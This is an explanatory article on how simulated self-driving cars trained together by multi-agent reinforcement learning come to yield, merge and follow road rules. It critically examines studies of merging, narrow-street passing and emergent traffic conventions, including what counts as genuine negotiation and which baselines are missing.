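# Negotiation and social coordination among vehicles that learn to drive together

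## How vehicles learn to drive together, and what counts as negotiation

Some researchers train self-driving software in simulated traffic where every car is a learner. Each car starts out driving more or less at random, receives a numerical reward for reaching its destination and a penalty for crashing, and adjusts its driving over a very large number of attempts. This method, in which several agents learn by trial, error and reward in a shared environment, is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Since about 2020, cars in several experiments have learned to give way at crossings, queue, merge in turn and sometimes force their way through, often without being instructed to.

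Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, call interaction with human road users a key challenge for automated vehicles, because an overcautious car holds up traffic and a car that behaves unexpectedly may cause a crash. Orderly behaviour among vehicles that learn to drive together is harder to interpret than it looks, because cars that line up at a narrow bridge may have learned to take turns or may have had nowhere else to go.

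### Learning from reward

A policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a vehicle observes into steering and acceleration. The reward is the number the vehicle receives at each step. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car gets +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, and it usually discounts later rewards, so a later arrival is worth less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a +1 received five seconds later is worth about 0.6.

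A common method for adjusting the policy is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The algorithm runs the current policy for a while and records what happened. For each action, it estimates the advantage A, which is how much better things went than the policy's average from that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within a limit. If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy braked in some situation with probability 0.10, and braking turned out better than average. With ε at 0.2, raising that probability above 0.12 does not increase the average any further until the next round of experience. On seven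 simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version with no limit averaged −0.39.

The algorithm only makes an action more likely when that action tends to come before a better outcome. A vehicle can learn to brake for a crossing car this way, even though nothing in the algorithm refers to other drivers.

The cars also learn under partial observation. In the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues use, a car observes its own state, neighbours within 50 metres and up to 128 nearby pieces of road, but not where the others are trying to go. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that a real automated car has much the same problem and must infer intentions from motion, context and traffic rules. In a simulator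 without horns, indicators or radio, a car can influence others only through its movement.

The simplest way to train many cars at once is independent learning, in which each car trains on its own reward alone and treats the others as part of the environment. But this environment keeps changing because the other cars are learning too. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, warn that optimising one car while treating the rest as part of the environment ignores that the rest are also making decisions, and can lead to risky or overly timid driving.

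Under parameter sharing, all vehicles use one network but act on their own observations, so every car's experience improves the same policy. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained drive the other cars. Driving experiments often combine the two, but they are separate choices. Parameter sharing determines how many networks there are, while self-play determines which co-players (other drivers in training or testing) a car meets. Self-play is attractive because the co-players improve as the policy does. Beating copies of yourself at chess is good practice for beating anyone, but self-play is weaker preparation for driving, which mixes private goals with a need to fit in with others. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that if a policy's only reward is for arriving safely, it may end up driving backwards, sliding along sideways or keeping to the wrong side.

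Many simulations also contain cars that do not learn. The standard one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing set out in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000). It sets a car's acceleration by a formula:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s\* is the sum of a standstill distance s₀ (2 metres), the distance covered in a time headway T (1.6 seconds) and an extra margin when the car is closing in. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration (0.73 m/s²) and the comfortable braking rate (1.67 m/s²). On an empty road, the first two terms bring the car up to v₀. Behind another car, the last term limits its speed,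 and at a steady 40 km/h the car settles about 20 metres back. The formula covers following in a single lane. It has no term for a car approaching from the side and no rule for who goes first.

### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars, A and B, reach an unmarked crossing together, and each can go or yield. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B goes | B yields |
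|---|---|---|
| A goes | −1, −1 | 1, 0.6 |
| A yields | 0.6, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The numbers are invented, but the order of the outcomes is realistic. Going first is best, going second means a short delay, both vehicles stopping means a longer one, and a crash is worst.

If B goes, A gets −1 by going and 0.6 by yielding, so yielding is better. If B yields, A gets 1 by going and 0.2 by yielding, so going is better. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, "A goes, B yields" and the reverse. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither car gains by changing its choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a game of the same form, in which two people cut off in a phone call must settle who rings back. Each would rather the other paid for the call, but both prefer either arrangement to a busy signal or silence.

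There is a third equilibrium, in which both cars behave alike and each goes with some probability p. For that to hold, going and yielding must pay the same:

−p + (1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3.

The cars then crash in 1/9 of encounters, both wait in 4/9, and exactly one goes in the remaining 4/9. Each car averages 1/3, which is worse than the 0.6 it would get by always yielding to a car that always goes. A traffic light that favours each car half the time would give both an average of 0.8.

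The outcome of learning depends on whether the cars can learn to behave differently from each other. If two cars learn separately and A happens to go slightly more often than one time in three, B does better by yielding. The more B yields, the more A gains by going, so the pair settles into one of the stable outcomes. If one shared network drives both cars and they have identical observations, any increase in going appears in both at once. Going then becomes the worse choice for both, and training pushes the probability of going back to 1/3. Yan and Liu caution that separate learners need not settle down in games generally. They do in potential games, where one function tracks what any player gains by changing its own behaviour. The two-car game is a potential game, but a given traffic simulation may not be.

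Including the other car's payoff in each car's reward hardly helps here. If each car trained on the average of the two payoffs and both behaved identically, the best average they could reach would be 0.35, with each going a quarter of the time. A neighbourhood reward, which averages the rewards at one moment of the vehicles within a set distance, changes what a car is rewarded for but does not by itself determine which car should go.

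*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) studies a minimal version of this problem, in which two agents score only if they choose opposite actions. If they share a deterministic policy and see the same thing, they always choose the same action, however long they train. In the experiments, standard methods stayed near a success rate of 0.5, about what random choices would give. The success rate rose to 1.0 when each agent drew a random number at every step and showed it to the other, which let the network treat the higher and lower numbers differently.

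Two cars that meet on the road usually differ in some way that can decide which goes first. One is nearer, or faster, or comes from the right, and a shared network can learn "go if nearer" without any random numbers. The cars must be able to observe the difference and agree on which of them it favors. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when the labels that told agents apart were removed, the agents' policies became fully symmetric and coordination failed.

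### Yielding, negotiation, coordination, convention

Yielding is giving up time or space so that another road user can go first. One driver can do it alone, as when a car on a side road waits for a lorry whose driver holds a steady speed and never glances over. Markkula and colleagues would not even count this as an interaction, because their definition requires at least two road users to behave as if influenced by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time.

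In negotiation, the drivers also settle who goes first through a sequence of moves in which each responds to the other. Suppose two cars meet where parked vans leave room for only one. Both slow down, B creeps forward, A stops, and B drives through. In the terms Markkula and colleagues use, by creeping forward B moved, signalled where it was about to go, and arguably asked A to wait. A model can represent yielding but not negotiation if it lets one driver respond to the other without actively influencing the other in turn. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, criticise most existing models for this limitation.

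A car that stops behind a stopped car isn't necessarily negotiating either, because the order of the cars is already fixed and a car controlled by the IDM formula would also stop.

Negotiation can also fail. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a learned car in simulation that pulled out to pass a vehicle while another came towards it. The learned car and the oncoming vehicle both braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the situation. This is the outcome in the bottom right cell of the table.

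Coordination is broader than negotiation. Drivers coordinate when they make compatible choices that depend on one another. For example, two drivers who both give way to traffic from the right coordinate without any back-and-forth. Each driver's choice makes sense only given the other's, but neither has to watch how the other reacts.

In the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that everyone follows, that each person does better by following as long as the others do, and that another workable pattern could have replaced. Driving on the right is a convention, but braking before a wall is not, because there is no equally good alternative. Lewis also required common knowledge, with everyone knowing that everyone knows, and so on. It is unclear what that would mean for a small neural network, so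 only the behavioural part of the definition is much use for learned drivers.

Agents trained together can learn a convention that fails with other partners. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that score +1 for choosing the same side and −1 for choosing different sides. One pair trained together may settle on left and another on right. Both pairs play perfectly, but an agent from one pair always scores −1 with an agent from the other.

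Researchers often use these words more loosely. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) credits its policy with greater "negotiation capacity" in a crowded crossing. The car using that policy waits for the others to pass and then proceeds, while a car using a comparison policy drives in and collides. The waiting car is certainly yielding, but whether it is negotiating depends on whether the other cars were also responding to it, which is unclear from the description.

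### What "unprompted" can mean

The same work states that its negotiation-like behaviour came purely from the competition during training. Claims of this kind are common in the field, and they can mean quite different things:

- The reward has no term for the behaviour, such as a bonus for yielding.
- A car's reward does not depend on how other cars fare. A neighbourhood reward gives this up.
- The car observes no rule or signal that settles the matter, such as a priority sign or a traffic light.
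- Training uses no human driving data.

An experiment can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Sisask and colleagues gave their cars no reward for yielding and no human demonstrations, but the cars could observe the lines where a driver on a side road should give way. Cornelisse and colleagues' simplest policy learned from only the sparse reward described above, without imitating anyone, but its starting positions and destinations came from recorded human traffic, so people had already arranged the scenes it learned in. Their main method adds 30 minutes or more of human driving as a guide, so any human-like courtesy in the resulting driving is partly prompted by that data.

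None of the four senses means "without incentive". A collision penalty already indirectly rewards a good deal of yielding, but it doesn't specify which car should yield, and most of the interesting claims are about that.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

When a video shows simulated cars taking turns at a bottleneck, one should try to rule out more mundane explanations before concluding that the cars are coordinating.

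The road layout may force cars to take turns. Treiber and colleagues reproduced the main kinds of congestion on German motorways, including stop-and-go waves, with identical IDM cars in a single lane, varying only the time headway. So a lot of orderly-looking traffic needs no learning or give-and-take. Changing the layout or the density tests this. If the cars still take turns when the road is wide enough to push past, or when there are too few of them to form a queue, the road alone does not explain the turn-taking.

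Alternatively, the reward may encourage the behavior directly. For example, a penalty for hard braking encourages a car to slow early, which looks polite. Researchers can test for this by removing the term and training again, but this is laborious when there are many terms. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned ones in Gigaflow, a large self-play system from 2025. A car trained with no collision penalty may also not learn to drive sensibly, so varying the size of that penalty is more informative than removing it.

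The measure may also have been high without any negotiation. If two cars each occupy a crossing for two seconds and arrive at independent random moments within a 40-second window, they overlap only about one time in ten, so drivers who ignored each other would score 90% "successful" crossings. Researchers can compute that baseline or choose scenes where it is zero. Sisask and colleagues chose such scenes, placing pairs of cars so that they would collide if both held their speed. Turn-taking needs a baseline too. In the two-car game, exactly one car goes in 4/9 of encounters even when the two choose independently, and in half of encounters if each tosses a coin.

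Finally, the policy may work only among its own copies. A car that barges into gaps does fine if every co-player has learned to brake for it. The test is to change the co-players, and the choice of replacement matters:

- In log replay, the other road users repeat recorded human trajectories and do not react. This exposes a car that relies on others to make room. It rules out negotiation, however, and it produces some crashes that are no fault of the policy, as when a replayed car drives into it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count at-fault collisions separately.
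- IDM cars do react, but by formula, and mainly to whatever is ahead of them.
- Policies from a separate training run can respond fully, and may have settled on other conventions.

Because self-play might overfit to the partners met in training, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tests its method with both log replay and separately trained partners, and reports that the gains hold in both cases.

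A policy that does badly among strangers on this last test may have learned a real convention that the strangers do not share, just as two populations that drive on opposite sides of the road each coordinate perfectly well but crash when mixed. Or it may never have learned to respond to other drivers at all. One way to tell is to watch how the car reacts when a co-player departs from the usual pattern, for instance by stopping when it would normally go. If the car adjusts, it is responding to the other driver, but if it carries on regardless, it was probably relying on the pattern.

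## Merging and narrow streets: early experiments with a few learning cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that an automated car needs human negotiation skills to overtake, give way and merge. Their test case was the double merge, where some cars need to move from the left lane to the right while others need to move from the right lane to the left, within a short distance. They used learning only to choose what the car should aim for, and a hand-built planner with hard safety limits worked out the path. Two experiments from around 2020 gave learning a larger role in deciding who goes first, and the researchers in both cases described the result as negotiation.

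### A zoo of drivers at a double merge

The earlier experiment, *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020), came from Apple. It used a two-dimensional simulation of a real double merge, with lanes traced from a satellite image. Each car started at one of three points and headed for one of three exits, both chosen at random, among up to about ten other cars.

The learning car sets its steering, acceleration and turn signal ten times a second. It receives a small top-down picture of the road and 76 numbers, which cover its own route and the position, speed, acceleration, heading and turn signal of the eight nearest vehicles. It isn't given their destinations, so it has to infer them from their turn signals and the last two frames of movement.

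The car gets +100 for reaching its exit, −500 for a collision and −250 for leaving the road. Smaller terms reward speed up to 15 m/s and penalise jerky steering and straying from the middle of the lane. Another subtracts 0.1 whenever the turn signal is on, to stop the car from signalling all the time. The reward has no term for yielding or for how other cars fare.

Tang trained the policy with PPO in three stages. In the first, all the other cars were rule-based. They used the IDM formula to keep their distance, and some also had a rule for changing lanes when the gap was large enough. Tang warned that a learner whose partners always yield will become extremely aggressive, so the second stage mixed 30% rule-based cars and 30% first-stage policies with 40% copies of the current learner. The third used 10% rule-based cars, 20% first-stage policies, 30% second-stage policies and 40% copies of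 the current learner. Tang calls this growing collection a zoo. Training took about ten million steps, or 278 hours of driving.

The table gives the percentage of 250 test runs in which the car reached its exit.

| Driver tested | Rule-based traffic | Half rule-based, half first-stage | Second-stage mix | Third-stage mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8 | – | – | – |
| First-stage policy | 94.8 | 77.2 | – | – |
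| Second-stage policy | 96.0 | 91.2 | 95.2 | – |
| Third-stage policy | 93.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 98.2 |

Tang's headline result, a rise from 63% to over 98%, compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differ in both the driver and the traffic. In rule-based traffic, nearly all of the improvement came with the first learned policy, before any self-play. When the rule-based cars failed, it was mostly because they didn't reach their exit. They collided in only 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.0% for the first learned policy.

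The second column gives better evidence for self-play. Half of the other cars there were copies of the first-stage policy, which had never met its own copies in training. The first-stage policy's success rate dropped to 77.2% and its collision rate rose to 12.4%, as one would expect of a car that had learned to count on others giving way, although Tang does not break down how those crashes happened. The later policies did much better in the same traffic, but they had trained with both kinds of car in it. The final policy had already met every kind of driver in all four mixes.

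*CoPark* (2026), a later parking experiment, was better designed for this purpose because it tested one fixed policy with three kinds of partner. The policy parked successfully in 84.7% of runs among IDM cars, 79.7% among cars replayed from recordings and 80.4% among copies of itself.

Tang measured success, collisions and departures from the road. The evidence for yielding, overtaking, defensive driving and signalling consists of sequences of still frames from individual test runs:

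- The car switches on its turn signal, waits until the vehicle beside it has accelerated, and then merges.
- Another vehicle is moving into the same lane from the far side, so the car speeds past and merges ahead.
- The car brakes hard for a very aggressive rule-based car.
- The car starts to move over, then drifts back towards the right of its lane after about six seconds.

These frames show that such events happened at least once, but without counts it is hard to know whether they were typical. Some also have simpler explanations, since a car following the IDM formula would also brake for a vehicle that cut in ahead of it.

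The signalling is more interesting because it reduces the car's reward, which suggests that the car gained something from it. However, the penalty of 0.1 is tiny compared with the reward of 100 for a successful merge, so the car could have kept signalling even if it helped very little. Hiding the signals from the other cars would show whether merging gets harder without them, but Tang reports no such test. Many of the remaining failures had little to do with negotiation. The most common cause of a crash was the car in front stopping suddenly.

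### Two cars and one lane

*Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021) studies just two cars approaching each other on a residential street. Six to eight cars are parked along each side, leaving one shared lane and a few gaps to pull into. Neither car has priority, and they cannot send each other messages. The setup is close to the two-car game, except that both cars keep moving and can change their actions several times a second.

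At each decision, a car can follow the shared lane at 8 m/s, pull over to the right, or stop in the shared lane. Ordinary control software turns that choice into steering and throttle. The choice holds for a random time between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, so neither car can tell exactly when the other will next decide.

What makes one driver more obliging than another is a number c, its cooperativeness, which varies at random between 0 and 0.5 in training. When the cars are within 80 metres of each other, each receives at every step

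reward = [(1 − c) · own speed + c · other car's speed] / 10

Getting through adds 8 to a car's reward, and running out of time subtracts 3. A collision subtracts 3 or the car's speed in metres per second, whichever is greater. Suppose one car drives at 8 m/s while the other waits. With c = 0, a car gets 0.8 per step for driving and nothing for waiting. With c = 0.3, it gets 0.56 for driving and 0.24 for waiting. With c = 0.5, it gets 0.4 either way, so it gains nothing by going first. Courtesy is therefore partly built into this reward, unlike Tang's.

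A car observes its own c but not the other car's, so it can judge the other driver only by its movements. Drawing a reward weight at random and showing it to the car is a form of reward conditioning and lets one network learn a range of driving styles. Apple researchers later used the technique on a far larger scale in Gigaflow. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that Gigaflow trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

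The learning method is called Discrete Asymmetric Soft Actor-Critic. It trains two networks, an actor that picks among the three options and a critic that estimates the long-run reward of each. During training, the critic also receives the other car's cooperativeness, steering and acceleration. This steadies its estimates because it can account for bad outcomes caused by an uncooperative partner, which the actor's inputs don't distinguish from chance. The actor uses only its own car's sensors throughout, and after training it drives without the critic.

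"Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping choices somewhat random. The actor learns to choose each option with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the critic's estimate for that option and α sets the amount of randomness. With α at 0.5, an option whose estimate is higher by 1 is about seven times as likely to be chosen. The cars therefore keep trying alternatives instead of settling early on one habit. Killing and colleagues also started with the easier streets, which have fewer parked cars and so more gaps. They then alternated between easier and harder mixes so that the cars would not associate a certain kind of street with a certain kind of partner.

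For testing, they gave each car one of six values of c and ran each of the 36 pairings on 1,000 streets. With its own c at 0.3, the best policy got through 99.5% of the time, whatever the other car's c was. The average success rate over many saved policies from three training runs was 99.09%. A standard method that trained each car independently reached 97.30%.

The street's geometry and a sensible hand-written rule are enough to resolve the great majority of encounters. One rule makes a car pull into the next free gap once the oncoming car is within 90 metres, and it succeeded 89.10% of the time. Another projects both cars' movement forward and sends the car to the furthest gap it can reach without a collision, and it succeeded 96.40% of the time. Learning cut the failure rate from 3.6% to about 0.9%.

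The rule-based cars failed mostly on nearly symmetrical streets, where both cars had the same options. The learned cars could get past each other there even with the same network and the same c. Killing and colleagues think this is because the learned policy responds to fine details of the other car's movement. Randomness probably helps too. The cars sample their choices and decide at irregular moments, so one is likely to slow first, and the other can then see it slowing. The random numbers that Patil and colleagues gave their paired agents helped in much the same way.

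Some direct evidence shows that a car's decision depends on its partner. Killing and colleagues' project page shows three encounters on the same street with the same policy, changing only the cars' cooperativeness values. More cooperative cars yield early. Two uncooperative cars play chicken, while two very cooperative ones dither, each waiting for the other to go. An uncooperative car can drive straight on if its partner yields early, but two uncooperative cars cannot both do so in a single lane. Since these pairings rarely fail, one car must usually give way, and it can tell that the encounter is different only from how its partner moves. A more convincing test would fix one car's cooperativeness and starting position, vary its partner, and count how often the first car's choices change. Killing and colleagues instead report success rates and travel times.

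### Why the mix of partners matters

A car can look responsive because all its partners behave alike. In the two-car game, a car that always goes scores 1 against partners that always yield, and an observer couldn't tell whether it was responding to them. If half the partners always yield and half always go, always going averages 0 and always yielding averages 0.4, while a car that recognises which kind of partner it has met and does the opposite averages 0.8. The more the partners differ, the worse any fixed habit does. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Could Help Solve Last Mile Delivery Challenges* notes that on a real street, a driver who always pulls over for oncoming traffic may never reach the end.

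Killing and colleagues went further than Tang by pairing policies from separate training runs. These pairs succeeded 99.05% of the time, almost the same rate as in self-play, and the spread across extreme pairings of cooperativeness shrank from 5.53 to 3.06. The suggested reason is that two copies of a policy share its weaknesses, whereas a policy from another run can often compensate for them. These results are good evidence that the runs had not each settled on a private convention, which would have made the mixed pairs do badly. However, all the policies had learned by the same method, from the same reward and on the same kind of street, and the team tested the algorithm only in simulation.

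A wider range of driving styles among partners can make coordination much harder. In *Learning to Model Diverse Driving Behaviors in Highly Interactive Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) returned to narrow-road meetings and tested policies against six driving styles, from wholly cooperative to wholly selfish. On the easiest road, cars trained by independent learning succeeded 98% of the time with one style of partner and 2% with another. Under the standard methods, the car on the left tended to push ahead while the car on the right held back, and the cars crashed when the right-hand one was aggressive too.

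A policy that trained among varied partners scored 68% to 95% on the same road. Part of that advantage came from having trained with such driving styles, but it also scored 58% to 97% with cars driven by the three standard methods, which it had not trained with. Varied training did not solve the problem on the hardest road, where the policy never got above 70% with any partner.

Tang's zoo gets its variety mainly from earlier versions of the learner. *Fictitious co-play*, described in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), applies the idea more systematically. It trains 32 partners separately and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained copy of each. These partners differ in skill, but they may all be trying to do the same thing.

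In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found that this can be a serious weakness. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, fictitious co-play produced partners that mostly fetched onions, so the agent trained with them hardly ever learned to fetch onions itself. An agent trained with partners that followed distinct strategies changed roles as needed, serving the soup when its partner fetched onions and fetching onions when its partner took the dish. Fictitious co-play and plain self-play both scored zero with their worst unfamiliar partner in two of the paper's four tasks.

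Varying the surroundings is not a reliable substitute for varying the partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained self-play agents on a foraging task with many goal positions, where two agents must meet at the same goal. The agents coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners. By that reasoning, the random parking patterns in the narrow-street experiment alone would not have prevented private conventions, and the hidden differences in cooperativeness may have mattered more.

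More variety among training partners isn't always better, either. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most behaviourally diverse set of Overcooked partners in their comparison, and the agent trained with it coordinated worse with strangers. They found that partners were more useful when they helped the agent learn to model what others were doing. For cars, that would favour partners that differ visibly in how they approach a gap, early enough for the other driver to respond.

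## Road rules that appeared at a simulated intersection

Tang's merging cars and the pairs on the narrow street had to negotiate each encounter as it happened. On real roads, lanes, signals and priority rules settle most encounters before two cars get close. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) asked whether learning cars would develop such rules without being taught them. They report seven: obeying traffic signals, keeping to lanes, letting the first arrival go first, signalling to the car behind, sorting into fast and slow lanes, keeping a safe following distance and slowing for pedestrians. They think imperfect sensors and a crowded road matter most for such rules to appear. The evidence is considerably better for obeying traffic signals and keeping to lanes than for the other five rules.

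### What the cars could see and do

The cars drove on a synthetic four-way intersection, a straight highway and real intersections taken from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving. One shared network drove all of them, and PPO trained it. At each step a car received

reward = arrival − crash − (1/T) · (change in action / largest possible action) − (1/T) · (distance left / distance at the start)

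T is the number of steps in a run. "Arrival" is 1 on the step when the car reaches its destination, and "crash" is 1 on the step when it first hits something or leaves the road. The third term penalises jerky driving and the last one penalises slowness. A collision removes a car from the run, and both cars receive the same penalty, whichever one caused it.

Under the reward's last term, a car that never leaves its starting point loses 1/T at every step, or 1 over the whole run, so permanent gridlock is as bad as an immediate crash. A car that drives steadily and arrives halfway through the run loses about 0.25. Waiting briefly for another car therefore reduces the reward only slightly. The formula has no term for lanes, signals or priority, and each car's reward depends only on its own trip.

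The cars sensed their surroundings through a simulated LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It sent out evenly spaced rays and recorded the distance to the nearest object along each, up to 50 metres. The policy received the readings from the last five steps, so it could infer how fast other cars were moving. To make the sensor noisy, the researchers set a random share of the rays to zero at every step. The policy also received the car's own speed and the distance and direction of its destination. When the car was near a traffic signal and facing it, the policy received a signal value of 0, 0.5 or 1.

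Pal and colleagues used two kinds of policy. With a fixed track, the car follows a preset path and chooses only its acceleration. This policy trains quickly but cannot choose a lane, so the researchers used it for the experiments on signals, right of way, messages and pedestrians. For the lane experiments, they used a learned curve. One part of the policy picks a smooth path at the start, based on the car's surroundings, and another controls acceleration along it. The researchers trained the two parts in turn, holding one constant while the other learned. The car cannot leave its path after setting off, so it cannot change lanes or swerve.

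### Obeying signals

At the synthetic intersection, every car had to drive straight across. A car training alone did not need the signal and did not follow it. As more cars trained together, fewer of them entered against the signal. More sensor noise also made them obey it more. A red signal affected a car's acceleration more strongly as the car neared the crossing.

The cars observed the signal colours only as numbers, and nothing told them which number meant stop. After training, Pal and colleagues watched each policy drive and assigned the three colours to the three numbers in whatever way best matched human use. This is fair for a convention, since any of the numbers could mean "go", but picking the best of six possible assignments after seeing the driving somewhat overstates the match. Assigning the colours from one set of runs and counting violations in another would avoid this. Because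 the numbers had no fixed meaning, cars from two training runs might also read the same signal in opposite ways, like the pairs in Muglich and colleagues' example that settled on left and right.

But relabelling doesn't explain the effect of crowding, because the car that trained alone didn't look law-abiding under any of the same six assignments.

Crowding creates the same problem as the two-car game, and a signal that differs between the two roads lets cars sharing one network act differently, so that one goes first. To explain the effect of noise, Pal and colleagues suggest that a car with good sensors can safely cross on red because it can see that the way is clear, whereas a car with poor sensors cannot. However, they added noise only to the LiDAR and left the signal intact. The cars therefore came to rely on a dependable signal when their view of the other cars got worse, and they might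 have relied on it less if the signal readings had dropped out too.

Noise also made the cars brake well before the intersection, because they had trouble detecting where it was. This general caution probably does not explain the better obedience by itself, since a car that merely arrived later, without using the signal, would reach a red light about as often as before.

A more direct test is to hide the cue from a trained policy. Sisask and colleagues later did this with stop lines and found that, for cars with perfect sensors, yielding changed in only one of 63 scenes.

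### Keeping to lanes

In the lane experiments, the policy chose how far to shift its path from the middle of the road. With 25% or 50% of the sensor's rays missing, cars kept to a consistent position more reliably than with a perfect sensor. At 75%, training converged poorly.

A rough calculation suggests why. The policy's input includes five steps of readings, so a missing reading matters little if the same ray worked in another step. At 25% noise, a ray is missing from all five steps about 0.1% of the time. At 50% the figure is 3%, and at 75% it is 24%, which leaves the car with no recent reading in about a quarter of directions. Some noise gives the cars a reason to be predictable, but too much may leave them with too little information to learn from.

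The rules also depended on the number of cars. With few cars, the policy kept them apart by having them loop as if around a roundabout. With more, the cars learned to follow both lanes and signals. Eight cars formed two lanes on the right-hand side of the road, and those that started further left took the inner one. Their sensors were perfect, so lanes can form without sensor noise if the road is busy enough.

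According to the study's project page, Fidler Lab's *social driving*, cars in four-car runs held their lane only until they had crossed the intersection, because their starting positions meant they couldn't collide with anyone after that. In eight-car runs, they held it all the way to their destinations. The layout therefore partly determined where lanes appeared, and the cars kept to them where collisions were possible.

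These lanes are a convention, but the cars don't negotiate it, because a car cannot change its curve when another approaches. Lanes are easier than a crossing for cars that share a network, since every car can do the same thing and keep right. Cars with separate networks would first have to settle on the same side.

The paper describes lanes on the right but doesn't report how many separate training runs settled on the left. If nothing in the simulator favours a side, about half should have. If every run settled on the right, some detail of the simulator probably caused it.

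In the highway experiment, ten cars drove along a one-way road, each with a rating that scaled its acceleration and top speed. The faster cars moved to the right and the slower ones to the left, the reverse of the usual arrangement in countries that drive on the right. This reversal is a hint that the cars were not simply copying human custom. Either arrangement stops slow cars from blocking fast ones. Because the policy observes the car's own rating, it can learn a rule such as "if fast, go right" that works without any exchange between the cars.

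The comparisons across noise and crowding are the most informative part of the study. In each comparison, the sensors or the number of cars changed while the reward and the road stayed the same, so neither the reward nor the road alone can explain why signal use and lane keeping also changed. The car that trained alone is an especially useful control because it shows that signal use depended on having other cars around. The size of the effects is harder to judge because Pal and colleagues plot them without giving violation rates. Another limitation is that the cars drove only among copies of themselves.

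### First come, first served

To study right of way, Pal and colleagues trained cars on fixed tracks through one nuScenes intersection. Under this rule, the first of two cars to arrive should also leave first. By the end of training, the cars followed it 85.25 ± 8.9% of the time. The error bars in the accompanying plot cover half a standard deviation on each side, so if the 8.9 was calculated the same way, the full standard deviation is nearly 18 percentage points.

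However, cars can score well on this measure without yielding. If two cars take equally long to cross the intersection, the one that arrives first also leaves first, even if neither slows down for the other, and even if their paths never touch, as when they drive straight across in opposite directions. The order reverses only if the later car takes less time to cross, by more than the gap between their arrivals.

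Suppose eight cars can drive straight through one another, arrive at independent random moments within a 20-second window, and each take a random time between 2 and 4 seconds to cross. About 97% of pairs would leave in the order they arrived. The paper's formal definition is stricter, because a car fails if it is out of order with any other car. (As printed, the formula counts the failure against the car that another car jumped ahead of.) About 90% of these cars would pass under that definition. The arrival and crossing times are invented, and the real baseline could be much lower, but 85.25% is not evidence of yielding until someone calculates that baseline.

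Fixed tracks make that fairly easy. One could run each car alone from the same start, record when it enters and leaves the intersection, and see how often the order holds. Only the excess over that figure could reflect yielding. The measure rose during training, and the cars failed to reach their destinations less often. The rise might be because the cars learned to give way, or because they learned to drive at similar speeds, which makes their crossing times more alike.

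Well-coordinated cars wouldn't necessarily score 100% either. When every car takes equally long to cross, serving the first arrival first minimises the average wait, as Pal and colleagues argue, but so does any other order that never leaves the intersection idle. If two cars are waiting and each needs two seconds to cross, swapping them only moves two seconds of waiting from one to the other.

When traffic comes from two roads, a strict queue can cause more delay than a flexible order. *Analyzing Traffic Delay at Unmanaged Intersections* (2018) compares the two. In the flexible order, a car gives up its turn if another can get through sooner, and cars from the same direction tend to pass in groups. Suppose cars from the same road can follow one second apart, while cars from different roads need three seconds between them. One car arrives from the north at 0 seconds, another from the east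 at 0.5 and a third from the north at 1. In order of arrival, they enter at 0, 3 and 6 seconds, for a total delay of 7.5 seconds. If the second northern car follows the first, the total is 3.5 seconds, but the eastern car loses its right of way.

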